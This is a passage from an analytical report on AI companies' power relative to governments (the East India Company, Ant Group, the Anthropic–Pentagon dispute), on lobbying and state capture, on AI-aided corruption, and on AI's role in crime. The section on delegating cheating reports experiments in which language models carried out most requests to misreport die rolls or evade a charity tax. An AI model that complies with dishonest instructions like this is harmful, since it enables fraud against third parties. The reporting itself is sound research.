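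Some of their premises are out of date. In April 2025 they wrote that unreliability was a major barrier to AI agents doing real work, and that AI seemed to have had a modest effect on professional programming. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google for overselling an operating system that its agents had built for $916, but acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks.

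Whether AI can do AI research is less settled. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a conference in Seoul the same month, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and that he was not very worried about self-improvement.

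By November their tone about institutions was more urgent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research group to study these bottlenecks. They still call institutions an important source of stability, but say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change" and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

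The speed of AI adoption in high-stakes work is the easiest part of their view to check, and they call it a key measure. Military use is an early sign that adoption may be faster than they expect. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran in 2026, about three years after its first release, while factories took far longer to reorganise around electricity.

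## Can an AI company defy a government?

Hadshar's route by which a company outgrows the world begins with the company earning 1% of world output, and she says no company earns that much yet. Her claim is easy to check, but only with a measure that means the same thing for companies and countries.

### How large the companies are

Market value is the wrong measure because it covers many years of profits. Revenue is annual, but adding it up across companies counts the same goods several times. Suppose a materials firm sells $10 of silicon to a factory, the factory sells a finished chip to a designer for $30, and the designer sells it to a cloud company for $100. The three revenues add up to $140, although the economy has produced one chip worth $100.

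Statisticians avoid this by adding up each firm's *value added*, which is its sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. If the materials firm buys no inputs, the figures here are $10, $20 and $70, which add up to $100. A company's value added is its contribution to GDP, so the two can be compared.

Companies rarely publish their value added, but their accounts allow an estimate. Nvidia took in $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and the goods it sold cost it about $62 billion, mostly for chips and memory made by other firms. That leaves roughly $153 billion. For Alphabet, which owns Google, it is easier to add up the components: $129 billion in operating profit in 2025, $21 billion in depreciation, and the pay of about 190,000 employees. Alphabet does not publish its total pay bill, but at an assumed average of $300,000 per employee, it would be $57 billion.

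| | Nvidia (year to January 2026) | Alphabet (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Market value at year end | about $4.6 trillion | about $3.8 trillion |
| Revenue | $216 billion | $403 billion |
| Value added (estimate) | $153 billion | $207 billion |
| Revenue as a share of world output | 0.18% | 0.34% |
| Value added as a share of world output | 0.13% | 0.18% |

The shares of world output are based on the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for 2025. GDP measures value added, and Nvidia's value added is closer to Slovakia's GDP than to Japan's, even though its market value exceeds Japan's GDP.

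Hadshar's claim therefore holds comfortably, since 1% of world output is about $1.17 trillion, nearly eight times Nvidia's value added. Even by revenue, a more generous measure, Amazon's 2025 sales of about $717 billion come to 0.6% of world output. Nvidia's growth is more concerning. Its value added rose by 57% in a year, and if that continued while the world economy grew by 5% a year, Nvidia would pass 1% in about five years. To do so, it would have to keep selling ever more chips to a handful of customers, who are borrowing heavily to buy them.

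A company's size is a poor guide to whether it will win a dispute with a government. SpaceX had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2022, according to documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, or about 3% of Ukraine's output that year. It still refused a request from the Ukrainian government in the middle of a war.

### A company with its own army

Unlike AI companies, the East India Company controlled territory, collected taxes and had its own army. It became the real power in Bengal after winning the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the early 1800s it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

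Parliament first gained leverage over the East India Company in 1772, when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 brought the company's government in India under some supervision from London, and another law in 1784 placed a government board over its political decisions. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years. Parliament used the renewals to end the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

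The company also resisted in London, where its supporters helped George III defeat a stricter bill in the House of Lords in 1783, and the government that had proposed it fell. Parliament eventually won, but it took 85 years from the first law to the last, and Indians had no say in any of it.

The East India Company's army did not help it against the British government, because the soldiers were in India while the directors, shareholders and courts were in London. An AI company whose systems ran Britain's ministries and weapons would be in a stronger position.

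### Ant Group

In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, gave a speech criticising financial regulators and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Within days, the Chinese authorities stopped Ant from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

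Ant then reorganised under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. Ant could not list or lend without the authorities' permission, so they did not need to send police or take shares.

The campaign also harmed the state's interests. It spread to other technology companies, investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting meant to encourage private business. But Beijing accepted those losses for more than two years, which is why, under the definition used here, Ant was never beyond its control.

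### Weaker states and foreign companies

Ukraine asked SpaceX for Starlink satellite internet in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on the service. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. Ukraine had to accept the refusal because no other supplier had a comparable network.

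Musk was not defying his own government, though. He later said that American sanctions kept Starlink off in Crimea and that he would have switched it on if the president had ordered him to. The president gave no such order. In 2023 the Pentagon bought several hundred terminals for Ukraine and, according to the *New York Times*, gained control over where they worked. Ukraine had been unable to get that control by asking, but the Pentagon was a paying customer with authority over SpaceX.

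Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, used a treaty instead. Honduras had passed a law allowing investors to set up zones with their own regulations and courts. When a new Congress repealed it in 2022, Próspera's American parent company took the country to arbitration under a trade agreement, claiming almost $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual output. Honduras withdrew from the convention that established the arbitration court, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. But the arbitrators let the claim proceed in February 2025, and the zone stayed open.

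Honduras could still send police to Roatán, but enforcing the repeal might leave the country with a bill it could not pay. Próspera had this leverage because other states had signed the treaty and their courts might help collect the money.

### Chips rented abroad

American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for years they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

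A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), can cover chips already installed in foreign data centres. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

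The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, according to The Vanguard USA, so it is likely to affect Chinese companies that train large AI models most. Losing rented chips would probably slow them down and might also push them to use more Chinese-made chips.

The government's legal position may be weak. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough. If a data centre owner sues, a court may have to decide.

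For about three years, companies avoided a rule by moving their computing to another country. The American government could eventually extend the rule abroad because the chips depend on American technology. It lacks that power over a company that rents Chinese chips in Malaysia.

### Asking a court to stop everyone

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's ban on unfair business practices, and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger of what they are building. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,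 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

A judge may be reluctant to halt an entire industry under a consumer law when Congress has chosen not to. Florida's narrower case against OpenAI may matter sooner. The state sued in June, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The timing suggests that the motion had some effect, although OpenAI could have had other reasons. The company can resume training whenever it judges the safeguards good enough.

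### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the closest any frontier AI company has come to an open fight with its own government. The account of how it began comes mainly from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

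American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had to rely on the department to follow these terms, because it could neither see what the department did with Claude nor block it.

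That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

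Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

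Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Her ruling did not require the department to buy anything from the company.

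The next day, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the government's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument by two votes to one, this time under a 2018 law on government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person need not mean any harm. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the court replied that the company shapes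 Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raised similar doubts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asking whether a logistics contractor that would not send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

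Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the label stands, and contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and remove it if told to.

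Anthropic still prohibits the two uses, and the department has kept its ban on the company. Anthropic lost government business but kept investors' confidence. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

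OpenAI made a deal with the department as Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI says that its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the department's dispute with Anthropic was about more than these two uses. Amodei suspected that they were weaker, and in a February memo to staff he called the safeguards reportedly agreed between OpenAI and the department "safety theater".

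The dispute is weak evidence that a company can defy a government, because Anthropic never broke an order. It declined a customer's terms, offered to leave and went to court, as any supplier may. Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act but never did, so the dispute didn't show whether Anthropic would have obeyed, or whether a model retrained by unwilling staff would have been useful to the military.

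### How the companies escaped control, where they did

A company can be beyond a government's control in four ways: by openly defying it, moving out of its reach, shaping the law or becoming too necessary to punish. Some fit these cases better than others.

| Case | Way of escaping control | Who gave way | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Influence in Parliament, and rule over land Britain wanted | The company, over 85 years | Loans, charter renewals and new laws |
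| Ant Group | None | The company, within days | Permission to sell shares and to lend |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Too necessary to punish | Ukraine | No other supplier |
| Próspera | Out of reach, through a treaty | Unresolved | The cost of losing the arbitration |
| Chinese companies renting chips | Out of reach, through foreign data centres | Too early to tell | American control over chips |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | None so far | No ruling | A court order, if a judge grants one |
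| Anthropic | A lawful refusal, short of defiance | Neither side | Exclusion from defence work |

No company in these cases kept doing something after its own government had lawfully ordered it to stop, as Walt and Drezner would expect. When a company got its way, the state it faced was usually foreign and weaker, as Ukraine and Honduras were, and the company had either an indispensable product or the support of another state's law.

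The cases offer little evidence about state capture, because it produces no open dispute to study, and they omit any deals that officials and executives made in private.

These cases are even weaker evidence about much stronger AI. Each government could see roughly what the company was doing, and none faced a company whose technology could outwit government officials. Each government also had time. By the end of November 2026, the Anthropic case had lasted nine months without a final judgment. If AI had sped up research tenfold, a leading company would have made as much progress in those nine months as it would in seven and a half years at today's pace.

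The government's response to Mythos is the most worrying detail for anyone relying on governments to stay in charge. Anthropic announced this powerful model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, in April 2026, about a month after the blacklisting. By mid-April White House officials were discussing collaboration on it with Amodei, and news reports that Lin cited described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it. Michael called it "a separate national security moment" but kept defending the label. The government could punish Anthropic over Claude because other companies offered something similar, but it was much less willing to do without a model that had no obvious substitute.

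## Does AI make corruption and the capture of governments easier?

Open disputes like Anthropic's reveal little about state capture, which often works through lawful influence. Part of that influence is visible, because American companies have to report their spending on lobbying and political committees their spending on elections. There are no such reports for corruption in the strict sense, such as bribery, and most claims about AI's effect on it rest on experiments and reasoning.

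### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Washington watchdog group POGO. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their filings for July to September add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods.

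These sums are large for AI companies but not for Washington. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). The newer companies seem to be catching up with the older ones.

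The amounts spent on lobbying are a poor measure of influence. At last year's sales, Nvidia takes in its whole quarterly lobbying bill in about five minutes, so money does not limit its lobbying. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared expense does not show that any decision changed, and that a topic on a lobbying form does not show which side the company took. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls, but Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chips and Nvidia against them.

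The industry's biggest known attempt to get a favourable law failed. In 2025 technology companies backed a clause in the budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Ynet, *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI*, 2026).

### The elections of November 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the congressional elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures in the table come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit.

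| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

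Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without help. An analysis by The Intercept, described in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

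Money can do more in a primary, since in a safe seat the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in one such primary. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million on his side. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Bloomberg puts the sum at $4.1 million. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

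Individual donors gave more than either network. Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections, for reasons that went well beyond AI. About $224 million supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

The industry was also unpopular. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, but it's hard to tell how many votes this changed. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more voters said the same of government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration.

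None of this looks like a captured legislature. The industry's money may still help block laws, which takes far fewer votes than passing them. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so 41 senators can usually stop it. Leading the Future's spokesman himself made the point about 60 votes after the election. Money can also deter members from pursuing laws, since one who watched Bores lose may quietly drop a bill, and no voting record would show it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, instead expects members to fear voters more than the industry's spending. The new Congress has not voted yet, so both views are guesses.

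### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document at the White House. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety standards. The text, most of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, sets out four layers of checks:

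1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The reports therefore go no further than the company's board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises the arrangement, there is no penalty for a breach, and nobody has to publish an audit. The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent, so a company can hire and pay its own auditor.

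The pact's wording is also weak. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with foreign investors for the US government, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise. The signatories use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and set standards together. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae.

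AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog, argues that the accord was an example of capture. The accord's text raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law. If Congress did so, six companies would have written rules that they already follow, while smaller rivals would have to build safety teams and board committees from scratch. But the blog also reports that these companies had spent September asking for binding federal oversight, and that the accord requires less than any of them had publicly demanded. Trump opposes robust regulation, so the weak text may reflect his wishes as much as theirs.

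A law based on the accord would be better evidence. If it let companies choose their own auditors and keep the results private, the argument that companies had captured the government would be much stronger than if it sent the reports to a regulator. In the meantime, the promise may have some legal force. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke a public commitment. The commission has already sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents.

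### Relying on the companies' knowledge

A company can also capture a government without paying or lying to anyone. Suppose an official has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The official needs to know how to test the model, what the results mean and what a fix would cost, and most of the people who know work for the company that built it. Even if they answer honestly, they will describe the risks their company measures and the remedies it has tried, so the limit the official sets is likely to end up close to what the company already does.

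This also happens in banking and medicine. It may be worse in AI because companies keep their newest models secret, pay far more than governments can, and change the technology faster than officials can learn it. National Law Review accepts that companies know things that regulators may not, and suggests that the government set requirements for controls and testing but leave many technical details to companies and auditors. That is sensible if the auditors are independent, but otherwise it leaves the most important decisions to the companies.

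Some policy work already depends on the companies. In December 2025, House Democrats set up a commission to "develop policy expertise in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). One of its chairs, Valerie Foushee, later won a close primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. Neither the partnership nor the spending is improper, and Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots. In August 2026, the White House met the leading companies about unpublished rules for frontier models, and smaller developers objected (Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) then asked the government to publish its framework so that Congress could see it.

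These examples show that companies have access to government, which falls short of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it capture only if industry has deliberately and repeatedly pushed regulation away from the public interest. Nobody has yet shown this for AI. Governments can reduce the risk of capture by employing people who can test models themselves, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute.

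So far, companies have mostly influenced governments with money, access and expertise, as railways and oil companies did long before AI. The AI-run lobbying campaigns that Hadshar imagines, one for each member of Congress, are still conjecture.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The best evidence on corruption in the strict sense comes from psychology. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so falsely reporting a six paid up to five cents more than the truth. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others gave the job to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

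| How participants reported | What they did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Typed in each result | about 95% |
| Through rules | Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Through examples | Chose past reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, partly inflated or always six | about 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

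Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and feel less responsible than someone who writes the rule "if it shows one, report six", knowing that this is cheating. The researchers had expected this pattern, but not that honesty would also fall in the rules group. The results barely changed in a second experiment, where participants could choose whether to use the program.

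The 15% figure is somewhat harsh, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as a partial cheat. The 95% may be too high, since the die appeared on a screen and participants could suspect that someone was checking. In an earlier experiment, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who received no advice reported an average roll of 4.22, compared with the 3.5 expected from honest reports. AI-written advice to cheat raised the average to 4.99, while advice to be honest had no effect. Human-written advice to cheat worked about as well, so having AI write the advice made little difference.

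Köbis and colleagues next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than the human. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. But the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a second task, where participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross.

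The team also tried to stop the models from cheating. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair did little to stop three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. Such bans are hard to use in practice, because someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The stakes were a few cents, and none of the participants was a public official. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will probably grow as people delegate more to AI. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has measured this growth outside experiments.

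### Fewer people who can refuse

Corruption in government often needs several people to cooperate. Suppose a minister wants to give a contract to a friend, and three officials must each sign. If each has a 40% chance of going along, the highest rate among the human assistants, the scheme succeeds 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If software that obeys 95% of the time replaces all three, it succeeds 86% of the time. If one official remains human, the rate is 36%. Real officials don't decide independently, since they share a boss and may share the bribe, so the true gap is probably smaller. The example still shows why removing people can matter more than making any one of them less honest.

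Software could also hide the favouritism. Governments buy roads, medicines and computers through tenders, competitions in which firms submit bids and officials score them. A corrupt official who changes the scores by hand has to do it for each tender, often in front of colleagues. A hidden rule in scoring software, such as a few extra points for firms registered in one town, would favour those firms in every tender without anyone having to meet. AI could also produce forged references, invoices and losing bids from firms that exist only on paper. These methods are plausible, but there is little public evidence of how often anyone uses them.

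However, an auditor can test software in a way that isn't possible with a bribed official, by running the same bids again with the firms' names and addresses swapped and checking whether the winner changes. This requires full access to the system, which the government may not have if the supplier treats the program as a trade secret.

### Finding rigged tenders

AI can also catch corruption. When firms agree in advance who will win a tender, the chosen firm bids first and the others submit slightly higher bids for show. Suppose four honest bids are $92,000, $97,000, $104,000 and $111,000, and four rigged bids are $100,000, $106,000, $107,000 and $108,000. The losing bids in the rigged tender are close together and well above the winning bid, because the other firms don't want to win by accident. One common test divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the spread (standard deviation)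 of the losing bids. The honest tender scores about 0.7 (5 ÷ 7), and the rigged one scores 6 (6 ÷ 1).

In *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (2019), Martin Huber and David Imhof trained a program on several such tests, using Swiss construction tenders whose history was known. They reported that it classified about 84% of tenders correctly. Its warnings would be less reliable in daily use than that figure suggests. If 50 of 1,000 tenders were rigged and the program were right 84% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 42 rigged tenders and 152 honest ones. Only about a fifth of its warnings would be right, so investigators would still have to check each one. Firms that learned how the test works could also spread out their bids to avoid detection.

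In 2018, the Ukrainian branch of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, introduced AI to search for suspicious public tenders across the country. Experts had first marked about 3,500 examples for it to learn from.

In its working paper *The Corruption Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), of which Köbis was lead author, Transparency International also warns that people with power could design, manipulate or apply AI systems for private gain. The United Nations has put more weight on the benefits. In December 2025 the countries that have joined the UN Convention against Corruption met in Doha and adopted a declaration encouraging governments to use AI to prevent and detect corruption. There is no count of the corrupt deals AI has caused or prevented to support either position. Even Transparency International's annual index measures perceptions of corruption among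 experts and business people, rather than corruption itself.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join the cabinet and take charge of public tenders. He promised tenders completely free of corruption and said Diella would take responsibility for them step by step. The program had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, developed it with Microsoft.

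The idea is appealing because a program has no relatives in business to favour. But the government did not say who would supervise Diella or how it would stop someone from manipulating the program. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Rama remained legally responsible, so Diella was closer to government software with an avatar and a title than to a minister.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concern the agency's contracts rather than Diella's decisions, but the two suspects ran the agency that built Diella, which was meant to end such rigging. Whoever controls the software that awards contracts could favour a firm in every tender at once, and in Albania it took human prosecutors from outside the agency to investigate the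 people in control.

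## How much has AI added to organised crime and terrorism?

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write to its victims, and 100 people send money. If 90 of them would have fallen for last year's template, AI added ten frauds. A police database that records every fraud involving AI would still count 100. Measuring what AI added requires estimating how many people the gang would have defrauded without the chatbot. Police forces can rarely do that, so most published figures count all crimes involving AI.

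Some figures are even weaker evidence of how much AI has added to crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) illustrated the rise of deepfake crime in South-East Asia with an increase of more than 600%, but this was an increase in mentions of deepfake-related content on the online platforms it monitored. An advertisement for face-swapping software counts as a mention even if nobody buys the software. In 2025 a working paper from MIT's business school and a security company attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT withdrew the paper after security researchers pointed out that it included old malware with no known connection to AI.

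Counts can also be too low, because victims who never suspect that a voice was fake will not report it as fake. Experiments avoid both problems by comparing people who receive AI-written messages with people who receive other messages, but their volunteers have no savings at stake.

### The size of organised crime

The existing estimates of organised crime are far below the 15% of the world economy in the Millennium Project's worst scenario.

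| Estimate | What it covers | Amount per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, published 2011 | Transnational organised crime in 2009 | $870 billion | 1.5% |
| Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group, 2017 | Eleven transnational crimes, about half of it counterfeit goods | $1.6 to $2.2 trillion | 2 to 3% |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Organised fraud and scams | $442 billion | 0.4% |

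The broad estimates are old and rely on guesses about crime that police never see. If police seize ten tonnes of a drug, researchers who assume this is a tenth of the trade will put the market at 100 tonnes, while those who assume a fifth will put it at 50. Figures for organised crime as a share of GDP also overstate its size, because they compare sales with GDP, which counts only value added. Fraud adds nothing to output, because it only moves money from a victim to a thief.

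The fraud estimate is more recent but not much more reliable. It appears in INTERPOL's account of a global fraud summit in March 2026, and comes from a survey that the Alliance scaled up to the whole world. A few people with very large losses can greatly change such a total. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL calling the figure "one estimate" and warning that many victims never report fraud.

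Errors of this size would not make the 15% figure plausible. If all other organised crime made up 3% of the world economy, fraud would have to supply the remaining 12%, or about $14 trillion a year. That is more than 30 times the Alliance's estimate and roughly $1,700 for every person alive, including the many who have no savings. Fraud can grow very fast for a few years, but victims would run out of money long before it reached that level.

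### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the most detailed official count of crimes that involve AI. Americans filed just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

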